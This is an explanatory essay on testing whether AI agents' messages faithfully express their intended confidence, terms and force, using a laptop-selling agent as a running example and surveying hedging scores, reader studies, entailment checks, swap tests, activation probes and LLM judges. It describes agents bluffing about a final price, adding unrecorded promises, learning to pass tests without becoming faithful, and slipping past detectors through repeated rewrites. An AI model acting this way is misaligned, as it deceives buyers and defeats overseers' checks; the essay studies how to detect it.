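Yona and colleagues found that their scoring method generally agreed with the survey. But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method on 300 answers and found a correlation of only 0.21 with human ratings, so the 2024 scores are less reliable than they first appeared. *MetaFaith*'s own version reached 0.67, and the version Gani and colleagues use reached 0.88 on short answers. Using a single number for each phrase also hides differences between readers. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) instead fits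 a distribution to each phrase, based on up to 180 ratings.

With both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, the faithfulness of an answer is

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its claims

For the battery, a flat "He replaced it in 2023" has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.6, so the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness is 0.6. If readers give "probably in 2023" a probability of 0.7, the gap shrinks to 0.1. An answer so hedged that readers give it only 0.2 has the same gap as the flat one, but it may lead the buyer to ignore useful information, while the flat one may lead them to pay too much.

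To compare models, Yona and colleagues use a score they call cMFG. They average faithfulness within each tenth of the confidence scale, then average the ten results. This prevents a model from scoring well just because it faced easy questions and was rightly sure of every answer. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5.

Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for wording that ignores confidence, and so does *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). But the formula gives some models of this kind a much higher score. If a model makes every claim sound half sure, its decisiveness is always 0.5. Its average distance from confidence levels spread evenly between 0 and 1 is 0.25, so it scores

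1 − 0.25 = 0.75

even though its hedges tell the reader nothing about which answers to doubt.

The GPT and Gemini models tested in 2024 never hedged unless the prompt asked them to, and without such prompts they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When prompts asked for hedging, the highest score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on one of two question sets, and the rest were between 0.51 and 0.63. The models often hedged high-confidence answers and stated low-confidence ones without hedging.

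### What later tests found

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions. Without special prompts, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The researchers then tried prompts that tell a model it is good at sensing its own confidence and give it examples of hedging language. These are the results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many about obscure people and things. The ranges cover prompts written by two language models.

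| Model | Simple request to show uncertainty | With examples of hedging | With examples and the claim of self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66–0.67 | 0.72–0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63–0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.68–0.69 | 0.72–0.74 |

Between half and roughly three-quarters of the improvement came from the examples alone. A model that sounded half sure of everything would score 0.75, and no score is higher than that, so some of the gain may come from hedging more rather than from hedging the right answers. Correlating decisiveness with confidence across individual answers would help separate the two.

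Newer models have useful information about their own reliability. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 7 percentage points, compared with 17 for the older Claude Sonnet 4. But a model with well-calibrated confidence can still use "probably" and "possibly" carelessly.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests whether models at least use hedges consistently. If a model always meant 90% by "perhaps", a reader who knew this could still interpret it. For each of 13 models, Liu and Cohan calculated the average confidence behind each hedge on one set of questions, then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence when it used the same hedge again. GPT-5's averages were off by 0.11 on new questions from the same set and by 0.26 on other sets.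 A reader who had learned what GPT-5 means by "probably" in medicine might therefore misread it in law.

For most models, the order of hedges by confidence was similar across tasks, but this was largely because the models were more confident when they didn't hedge. With unhedged sentences left out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. A reader can therefore learn much less about these models' confidence from which hedge they use than from whether they hedge at all. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a low error of 0.12 across tasks, but its confidence varied little from hedge to hedge, which makes it easy to predict. Its rank correlation was only 0.32, even with unhedged sentences included.

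Gani and colleagues compared two small models with versions trained on long reasoning texts and found that the trained versions wrote more hesitations and self-corrections without being correspondingly less sure. On graduate-level questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence rose slightly on both measures used. For Qwen2.5-7B, decisiveness fell by 0.38 and token-based confidence by only 0.09. The researchers scored the reasoning steps, so a user who sees only the final message might never see much of this hesitation. Prompts like those in *MetaFaith* made the reasoning models in the study more accurate but barely changed the faithfulness of their wording.

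A model that avoids the problem by refusing to answer whenever it is unsure also withholds many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong and whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods do. To cut its errors to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers. The paper recommends hedging instead, so that a user who reads "I am uncertain" knows the model might well answer differently if asked again. With a hedged answer, the laptop's buyer could still learn that 2023 is likely, and ask for a receipt.

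### What readers believe

All these scores use a model in place of a reader. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested human readers in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Each of 301 participants saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. They couldn't see the model's own confidence, and most had no expertise in the subjects, so they had to rely on the wording.

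In the first experiment, participants read the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give about 0.5.

| Model | Model's own confidence | People who read its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (mini version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

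The models had information about which answers were doubtful, but most of it didn't reach the readers. People also overestimated how often GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. These models are old, and the researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of confidence, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in everyday use of current models.

In the second experiment, explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest versions gave only the answer and the phrase. People were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty and when the explanation was longer. The extra text didn't help them spot mistakes, and their score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A selling agent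 that adds three sentences about battery care to a doubtful date may therefore make the date more believable without giving any evidence for it.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. In this subset, readers' judgments of the answers were better calibrated, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, presumably because they could know that an answer was doubtful without knowing the right one.

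Asking a model to sound unsure can also change the facts it states. One question was about two carts that collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 had the right answer, that they then have the same velocity. When the prompt told it to say it wasn't sure, it invented a reason for doubt, adding that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

### One request in four forms

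The faithfulness formula can't measure the force of a request or a final offer, because neither has a probability, as a claim about a battery does. *Improvising Linguistic Style* (Walker, Cahn and Whittaker, 1997) offers another approach, using computer characters that word the same request differently depending on whom they are talking to. It starts from four forms of request taken from an earlier planning system. The examples below apply these forms to the laptop's collection requirement and show how each might go wrong.

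| Form | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Do it | "Collect it from my house." | The buyer finds this rude and goes elsewhere |
| Can you do it? | "Can you collect it?" | The buyer says no and expects delivery |
| I can't do it | "I can't bring it to you." | The buyer asks for it by post |
| I want it | "I'd like you to collect it." | The buyer takes a condition for a preference |

The characters can also hint. Walker and colleagues use a scene from *Casablanca* in which Victor Laszlo orders two cointreaux. He could instead hint by saying "We don't have two cointreaux yet", but a waiter could agree with that and not bring the drinks. Hints often succeed when both people understand the situation. In the film, Laszlo says only "I reserved a table", and the waiter takes him to it. A stranger reading a sales message has less context for understanding a hint.

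To choose a form, the program adds three numbers, each between 0 and 50:

threat = social distance + hearer's power + imposition of the act

How directly the character speaks depends on the sum of imposition, distance and power. The character speaks directly when the total is 50 or less, appeals to the hearer's wish to be liked from 51 to 80, leaves the hearer room to refuse from 81 to 120, and hints above 120. Rejecting an offer has an imposition of 30. If the buyer is a friend, with a distance of 5 and a power of 5, the total is 40 and the seller can just say no. If the buyer is a stranger, with a distance of 40 and a power of 20, the total is 90 and the seller refuses much more softly.

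The sum is the same whether or not the refusal is final. The imposition depends only on the kind of act, so an opening offer and a last offer both count as 25. Walker and colleagues acknowledge a related flaw, that asking someone to pass the salt counts as much as asking for five dollars, and they describe their values as illustrative. An agent that used this method could express every term of the laptop record politely and still lose "final=yes". A safer design would treat finality as content the sentence must express, and let politeness affect only the words around it: "I'm sorry, I know it's more than you'd hoped, but 225 is my final price."

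The characters also hedge out of politeness. The program can turn "I reserved a table" into "I believe I reserved a table" to leave the hearer free to disagree. A reader can't tell this from real doubt, and a decisiveness score would count it as a loss of confidence.

### Refusals and warnings

One of the program's refusals, "I'm sorry, I can't. Normally I'd love to", is tactful at the expense of force, as was the seller's reply to the bid of 90. A buyer who hears "I could do 225" and reasons like the pragmatic listener in the Rational Speech Acts model will conclude that the price isn't final, because the seller would otherwise have said so.

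An agent can be unsure about a danger but firm about what someone should do. Suppose it estimates a 30% chance that a laptop's charger is faulty and decides that the owner should unplug it. If readers take "The charger might be faulty" to mean about 30%, the sentence gets a perfect faithfulness score, but it leaves out the instruction to unplug the charger. "Unplug the charger, because it might be faulty" conveys both the doubt and the instruction. "You might want to unplug the charger" makes the instruction sound tentative, although the agent was unsure only about the fault.

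Steyvers and colleagues show that people adjust their beliefs to hedges, but they tested quiz answers, so their results don't show how often people ignore a hedged warning. Models may say less about probabilities when the stakes are high. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. This may be an attempt at tact, but it gives worried users less information about the size of the risk.

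### Whether preference training is to blame

Many developers train models on human preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters mark down answers that admit uncertainty, so models learn to sound sure. Raters might also prefer agreeable refusals. If so, the same training would make facts sound firmer and refusals softer, which are the two errors in the laptop conversation.

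*The Polite Liar* argues mainly from how the training works. Its account is plausible because longer explanations raise readers' confidence without improving their judgment, so raters who can't check an answer may reward it for sounding complete. Liu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, having tested the small model Tulu3-8B after each stage of its training. Their correlations compare average decisiveness with average confidence over whole sets of questions.

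| Training so far | cMFG without a special prompt | cMFG with the best simple prompt | Correlation of wording with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Then preference training | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Then rewards for checkable answers | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Preference training did not change the cMFG score measured without a special prompt, but the correlation between wording and confidence disappeared. This fits the accusation, although the result comes from one small model and the correlation is between averages. Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from the third column, that reinforcement learning may help models follow instructions to express uncertainty, but the gains there are only 0.01 and 0.02.

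Other results count against preference training as the sole cause. The base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which had no such training, scored 0.45 and 0.47, below the 0.51 and 0.52 of the versions trained to follow instructions. Human judges can also like hedged answers, and they preferred those written with the *MetaFaith* prompts in 83% of comparisons. But the other answers came from a model that had also been asked to show uncertainty, so this doesn't show that people prefer careful answers to flatly confident ones.

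Training can also reward wording that conveys the right level of confidence. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes LACIE, a method that trains a model with a simulated listener who accepts or rejects its answers. LACIE aims to have the listener accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, so it does not reward the model for sounding sure when it is wrong. It also covers indirect signs of confidence, such as background detail or a claim of expertise, which a count of hedging phrases would miss.

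Some softening is intended, and a designer shouldn't train it away. If the owner wants the buyer to keep bidding, "I could do 225" is a good sentence, and the record should have "final=no". If the owner wants to be firm without being rude, the agent can apologize and still make clear that the price is final.

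## How to measure whether the words carry the intent

Before a message goes out, the laptop's owner wants to be sure that it mentions Friday and doesn't promise a charger. Counting slot placeholders would show that Friday was missing, but not that the message promised a charger or failed to convey finality. Other tests can find more, and they differ mainly in what they compare the message with: a stored record, a reader's understanding, the agent's activations or its later actions.

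### Two-way entailment

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* (Dušek and Kasner, 2020) uses this relation to test programs that put data into words. The test compares a record with the message generated from it. A template first turns each entry of the record into a plain sentence, such as "The offer expires on Friday." Each check then gives two texts to a model trained on entailment, which assigns a probability to each of three outcomes: the second text follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The check passes if "follows" is the most probable outcome.

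The program looks for omissions by checking whether the message entails each fact separately, and for additions by checking whether all the facts together entail the message. In one published example, the record describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text reads "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The model gave a probability of 0.97 that the text entails the location, but only 0.04 that it entails that Blue Spice is a pub. It gave a probability of 0.11 that the record entails the text, because the record doesn't mention children. The program therefore reported an omission and an addition.

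On the laptop message, the test should find that the deadline and the finality are missing and that the message adds something. It can't identify the addition as the charger, because it checks the whole message for additions at once. It also doesn't report contradictions separately. If the record says the buyer collects the laptop and the message says "I'll bring it round", neither entails the other, so the program would report one omission and one addition. The model's "contradicts" output is a poor substitute, because it gave the missing pub a 0.87 probability of being a contradiction, although a pub can admit children.

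| Texts checked | Standard of comparison | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant descriptions by many programs | A handwritten script | 93.3% |
| Restaurant descriptions by one program | Experts | 97.8% |
| Restaurant descriptions by people | Experts | 70.0% |

On WebNLG, the collection of facts on many subjects, the test agreed with crowd workers' ratings just over 75% of the time. Dušek and Kasner re-examined 100 disagreements from WebNLG and 100 from the restaurant collection, and found that their test had been right in 42 and 45 of them, respectively.

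The 70% figure for human writing is the most relevant to current agents, which vary their wording much more than the programs of 2020 did. The test was weak on phrases that need interpretation, and rejected "cheap" for a price below £20. The entailment model is also old, and evaluators can now run the same checks with a general-purpose language model.

The check for omissions assumes that every fact in the record belongs in the message. If a generator is supposed to select facts, Dušek and Kasner recommend checking only the selected ones, which for the laptop are the terms the agent has decided to tell the buyer. To check for leaks, an evaluator can give the same model the message and the sentence "The seller would accept 210". The message should not imply that sentence.

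### Asking readers to recover the intent

In *back-inference*, a reader sees the conversation and the message but not the record, and answers questions about what the speaker intended. The evaluator then compares the answers with the record. If readers choose among four equally common deadlines and get 70% right, part of that is luck, since guessing would give 25%. The corrected score is

(share correct − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60

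A corrected score of 0 means the reader did no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect recovery. With 100 answers, the 95% range around a score of 0.6 runs from about 0.48 to 0.72, so a small difference between two agents could be due to chance. The chance level must also account for how common each answer is. If 70% of sellers set no deadline, a reader who always answers "none" gets 70% right without reading anything, and the corrected score is 0.

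Back-inference measures what a buyer understands, so it gives credit for content that the message only implies. It also exposes misleading silence, because most readers of the laptop message would answer that there is no deadline. It misses additions unless some questions, such as whether a charger is included, have "the seller didn't say" as the right answer. To measure force, the evaluator can ask readers what they would do next. If half of them would reply to a final offer with a bid of 210, the message has failed to convey that the offer was final.

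A program is cheaper than a panel of readers, but one that learned alongside the speaker may understand a private code that buyers don't. Its scores may also be inconsistent. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had the language model Gemma 4 turn pairs of documents into lists of subject-relation-object facts, then scored how far the lists overlapped. Identical documents should score 100, but they averaged 58 because Gemma often extracted different facts from the same text. In one sentence about the christening of a sloop named *Stork*, it attached the date to "the half-built sloop" on one pass and to "Stork" on the other, which lowered the score to 33. Pairs in which one document had an altered sentence outscored identical pairs of the same length about 40% of the time, close to the 50% expected if the alteration had no effect.

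Aksoy and colleagues suggest less random output and looser matching as remedies. Anyone who uses a program as the reader should run it twice on the same message before trusting any difference it finds between two messages.

### Changing one part of the intent

To run a *swap test*, the evaluator must be able to edit the intent and regenerate the message. If the evaluator changes Friday to Monday in the laptop record and nothing else, the new message should mention Monday and convey the price, the collection and the finality as before.

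*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses paired edits to test language models that judge texts, and scores them with two rates. *Sensitivity* is how often the verdict changes when an edit should change it. *Invariance* is how often the verdict stays the same when an edit should not change it. Both rates can also be measured for a generator, by editing its record and checking whether its message changes. Chen and colleagues prove that neither rate limits the other, so an evaluator needs to report both. For example, a generator that ignored its record and wrote the same offer every time would have perfect invariance and no sensitivity.

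Two messages from an unchanged record will also differ if the model samples its words at random. The evaluator should therefore generate several messages from each version and compare their content instead of their wording, both between versions and among messages from the unchanged record. If the finality disappears from 8% of messages before the swap and 10% after, changing the day accounts for at most two percentage points of the loss.

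The swap test finds parts of the record that don't affect the message. Cicero's question to Russia about Norway would fail it, because the question was the same whether or not Cicero planned to move against Russia. That is an error only if Cicero was supposed to tell Russia its plan. The test also finds terms that the generator has merged. In "225 if you pick it up by Friday", changing the offer's deadline also changes the buyer's deadline for collecting the laptop, although that part of the record hasn't changed.

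Comparing the two versions misses any promise that appears in both, such as the charger. The evaluator also has to check that the new value is correct, because a generator that always wrote the day after the deadline would change its message with every swap and be wrong every time. The result describes how the generator usually behaves and can't establish what happened in the particular message a buyer received.

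If an agent has no record but writes out its reasoning, the evaluator can make the same edit to the reasoning. The edit must change nothing else, which is hard to ensure. Chen and colleagues wanted neutral padding for some of their sentences, but the model that wrote it used phrases such as "as is well known", which add a claim. In the first batch of 46 padded sentences, 67.4% claimed more or less than before, according to a majority of the human annotators. Three new prompts didn't solve the problem. A program that blocked a fixed list of phrases cut the figure to 10.9%.

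### Comparing the message with the activations

A selling agent may write that 225 is its final price when it is ready to take 210, and this may not show up in either the record or its reasoning. A probe of the model's activations might detect it. The evaluator trains the probe on conversations in which the agent did or didn't later accept less than its stated final price, applies it just before a new message begins, and counts how often its prediction disagrees with the message. The count is meaningful only when compared with the probe's error rate on conversations it wasn't trained on.

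Activation-to-text methods let the evaluator ask any question, whereas a probe answers only one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In their example, the model being examined had learned to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed both the goal and the word.

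A right answer doesn't prove that the oracle has read an intent. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text. For example, the oracle might report the owner's minimum of 210 only because the instructions mention it.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests whether a model could answer the same questions from the original input text alone, and finds that for some tasks the activations seem to add nothing. An evaluator can run this control first and count only the oracle's improvement over it. Even then, the agent may not be using the information the oracle reports, as with the grid-world agent that walked into walls.

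### Comparing the words with later actions

Testing *follow-through* means extracting each commitment from an agent's messages and measuring the share that its later actions kept. This test would catch the deadline missing from the laptop offer once a buyer accepted on Saturday and the agent refused, but it wouldn't show why the deadline was missing. It also misses messages too vague for any action to contradict. Extraction can create false mismatches, as it did for the Diplomacy detector and the phrase search in the poker study.

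When an agent works through software, an evaluator can check exactly what it did. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) tests voice agents on calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel department and an IT help desk. After each call, a program compares the final database with the one the scenario requires, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. To measure follow-through instead, an evaluator would work out the required database from the agent's promises. For example, if the agent told a caller that it had waived a fee, the database should show the fee as waived.

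An agent can do the right thing and still describe it wrongly. GPT-Realtime-1.5 left the database in the correct state in 74% of trials, but it averaged only 0.36 out of 1 for staying faithful to company policy, its tools' results and what the caller had said.

An evaluator can sometimes check an agent's words before it acts. Smolin and Wilder also tested whether an estimated belief could predict answers for kinds of decision, and subject areas, that were missing from the data used to fit their model. For the most capable language models it predicted them well, accounting for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. An evaluator could therefore ask copies of the selling agent several questions whose answers depend on how likely it thinks the buyer is to pay 225, and check whether those answers fit what it told the owner.

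A single answer that doesn't match a model's stated probability is weak evidence that the model was insincere. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, a model is more likely than not to accept a bet once the log-odds of its belief exceed −α/β. With α = −1 and β = 2, that happens at a probability of 0.62. Because of how it handles bets, such a model could sincerely report a 60% chance and still turn down a bet that is profitable on average whenever the chance is above 33%.

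### When the comparison itself is wrong

In any test where nobody logged the intent, the evaluator compares the words with a *proxy*, such as the written reasoning, a probe's reading or a later action, so a mismatch may come from an error in the proxy. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the same difficulty for explanations. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

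If the message calls 225 final but the probe indicates that the agent would take less, the agent may be bluffing, or the probe may be reacting to the buyer's low bids. An evaluator can estimate how often the probe is wrong by running it on conversations in which a planner fixed the intent beforehand, although the error rate may differ for agents without a planner.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfaithful messages are rare. If 1% of 10,000 messages are unfaithful, a detector that catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the faithful ones will flag 90 unfaithful messages and 495 faithful ones.

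| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Faithful | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged messages, about 15%, are unfaithful, so a flag is a reason to check the message again but not a basis for accusing an agent of deception. Among unflagged messages, only about one in 940 is unfaithful.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last few unfaithful messages. A detector that caught all 100 unfaithful messages would raise the share of flagged messages that are unfaithful from 15% to only 17%, while one that flagged 0.5% of faithful messages instead of 5% would raise it to 65%. Running a second detector with the original rates on the flagged messages would raise it to 77%, but only if the two detectors made their mistakes independently, and two language models that read the same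 message may well make the same mistakes.

The detector can also estimate how common unfaithful messages are:

estimated rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (share caught − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. But if the evaluator had measured the false-alarm rate as 5.5%, the estimate would fall to 0.4%. When unfaithful messages are rare, a half-percentage-point error in the false-alarm rate can more than halve the estimate. Estimating rates of 1% or less therefore requires measuring false alarms on a large set of faithful messages.

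### Language models as judges of meaning

Most of these tests need something to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, and that is now often a language model. Several recent studies report that these models agree well with people. *EVA-Bench* reports agreement beyond chance of 0.78 to 0.85 between judge models and human linguists on four measures, about the same as or better than between two linguists. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* reports that GPT-5.1's error counts for each text generator as a whole correlated above 0.90 with human annotators' counts.

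Comparing whole systems is easier than judging one message, because mistakes in single verdicts partly cancel out. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) examined single verdicts by reviewing 216 passages that six models had marked, either for errors in texts written from data or for propaganda techniques. It found that 49.5% of the marks were fully correct, rising to 56.4% for the reasoning models. Crowd workers who had passed a qualifying test did no better, with 45.3% of their marks on the data-based texts correct. Newer models may do better, but that can't be reliably confirmed with human labels of this quality.

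High agreement can also come from a test with few errors to find. In *Brittlebench* (2026), GPT-5 and human experts agreed 94% of the time on whether an edit had preserved a question's meaning. Yet GPT-5 judged that only five of 2,400 edits had changed the meaning. If it accepted edits at a similar rate in the set that the experts rated, nearly all of the 6% disagreement consists of edits that the experts rejected and GPT-5 accepted.

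Chen and colleagues tested for such blindness directly. They made small edits to scientific claims and kept the edits that at least two of three human annotators said made the sentence claim more. Seven judge models then graded the claims, and the researchers set each judge's cut-off so that its verdict stayed the same on at least 90% of harmless edits. These are the averages.

| Edit | Verdict changed |
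|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "some" to "most" | 44.5% |
| Extension to another field | 44.5% |
| Deleted condition | 37.9% |
| Added intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Deleted hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |
| Harmless changes of format, register or order | 5.5% |

The judges did worst on changes of force. Even the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught only half of the edits that made a claim firmer, including those that deleted conditions. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so a stronger model may catch more. The force edits only made claims firmer, so the experiment doesn't show how often a judge would notice the opposite mistake, such as the laptop seller's final offer that came out tentative. Until someone tests that, an evaluator should ask about force in a separate question and check the answers against human readers.

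Relying on a single similarity score is especially risky. Aksoy and colleagues asked seven models to rate, from 0 to 100, how closely a text matched the meaning of a copy with one sentence altered. All seven penalized an inserted "not" most, a changed name less, and a swap of "and" and "or" least, but they used the scale very differently. For a single sentence and its negation, GPT-4o gave an average score of 18 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave 52. When the negated sentence was in a document of 15 to 19 sentences, Sol gave 99% of the pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. With a pass mark of 90, Sol would let through nearly every such error. Because a mistake lowers the score less in a longer message, the evaluator should ask about each term separately.

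Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it with edits whose effect on the score is known. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) uses paraphrases and changes of layout or length, which shouldn't affect the score, and edits that should. For the laptop offer, a useful set would include changing "225" to "252", removing Friday, softening "final", and rewording the offer without changing its meaning.

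### When the agent speaks aloud

Voice agents add another step where the intent can get lost. Many of them write text and pass it to a speech generator, so the text may contain the right price while the caller hears a wrong one. Bogavelli and colleagues use a model to compare the recording with the intended text, focusing on names, dates, codes and amounts. Across 12 systems, average scores on this comparison ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1. The typical error was a substituted or dropped character in a code, which a caller can't detect from context.

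Some newer systems go directly from speech to speech, so there is no intended text to compare with the speech. For these, the judge checks whether the agent correctly says the important details from the caller's turns and from the tools it used. This is also a proxy, because it can detect a wrong confirmation code but not a warning that the agent meant to give and left out.

When an agent mishears a caller, the error can look like a failure to express its intent. If it hears "fifteen" as "fifty", its reply may express its intent perfectly and still be wrong for the caller. Among systems with a separate transcription step, those that transcribed less than 70% of important details correctly completed 37% of their tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. An evaluator therefore needs a record, for each turn, of what the agent heard, what it intended to say, and the audio it produced.

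### A combined protocol

No single test covers omissions, additions, contradictions and force, but together they can, if the intent exists in writing before the message does. For the laptop, the procedure could look like this:

1. Log the intent before generating any text, with a time stamp. Mark each part as something to tell or something to keep private, and state the force separately:

   `tell: price=225, collection=buyer, expires=Friday`
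   `force: final`
   `keep: minimum=210`

2. Check every term separately and keep four scores. The laptop message has one omission, one addition and no contradictions, and its force is too weak. A single total would hide the difference between a forgotten deadline and an invented promise.

3. Give a sample of messages to people who resemble real buyers, together with the advertisement and the earlier conversation. Ask them about the terms, about things the seller never mentioned, and about what they would do next. Correct the scores for chance.

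4. Whenever the intent changes, compare the new version with everything the agent has already told the buyer. If a higher bid makes the agent drop its offer of 225, it should withdraw the offer before the buyer relies on it.

If the agent later breaks a commitment, the log also gives an investigator the record needed to find out why.

In an agent without a planner, the language model has to write the record, so the record, like the message, may not match what drives the agent's behaviour. Swap tests on a sample can show whether editing the record changes the message, and follow-through can show whether the agent acts on it. Evaluators should also keep some tests out of training, because an agent trained on a test may learn to pass it without becoming more faithful.

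### Checking a message before it goes out

The same comparison can run before the agent sends a message, and a message that fails can go back for rewriting. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 9 seconds to mark the errors in a text, at about one cent per text, and o3-mini took 22 seconds, at about a third of a cent. A buyer of second-hand electronics won't notice such a delay, but a caller will. Among the *EVA-Bench* systems that write text before speaking, the three most accurate already took more than five seconds on turns that involved a tool. A simple program can compare prices and dates almost instantly, so a voice agent might check those every time and leave the rest for review after the call.

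Checks can also make messages bland, because a judge can find fewer additions in a message that contains less. Cicero's filters favored vague messages for similar reasons. *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* guards against this by also measuring how much of the input each text covers. Its specially trained small models made fewer errors than models of the same size without that training and covered more of the data, so they hadn't gained accuracy by writing less.

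Scoring omissions likewise helps preserve the terms of the laptop offer, but not its tone. A strict entailment test would reject "Thanks for getting in touch" as an addition because it isn't in the record, so the check for additions should apply only to new facts and commitments.

Stricter checks reject more faithful messages. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, an agent that sends 200 messages a day would hold back about ten faithful ones and catch most of the two unfaithful ones. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), which uses edited texts to test probes, applied a much stricter filter, accepting an edit only if two judge models both approved it. By human labels, 83% of all the edits were correct, compared with 94% of the accepted ones. The filter removed 84% of the failed edits but also half of the correct ones, partly because of awkward language or changes that the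 human labels didn't cover. If an agent's messages were filtered at these rates, it would need an average of 2.3 attempts for each message it sent.

Even that filter let through 52% to 88% of the small factual changes the researchers planted, because its rule tolerated minor changes in meaning. The rule for a selling agent has to specify that a different day of the week is not a minor change.

Repeated attempts can also defeat the check. Suppose the generator's messages are always too polite to convey that an offer is final, and the detector misses one such failure in ten. If the program keeps rewriting until a message passes, it will need about ten attempts, and that message will still sound negotiable. A limit of two or three attempts prevents most of these false passes. After that, the agent can use a template with the exact terms or ask the owner.
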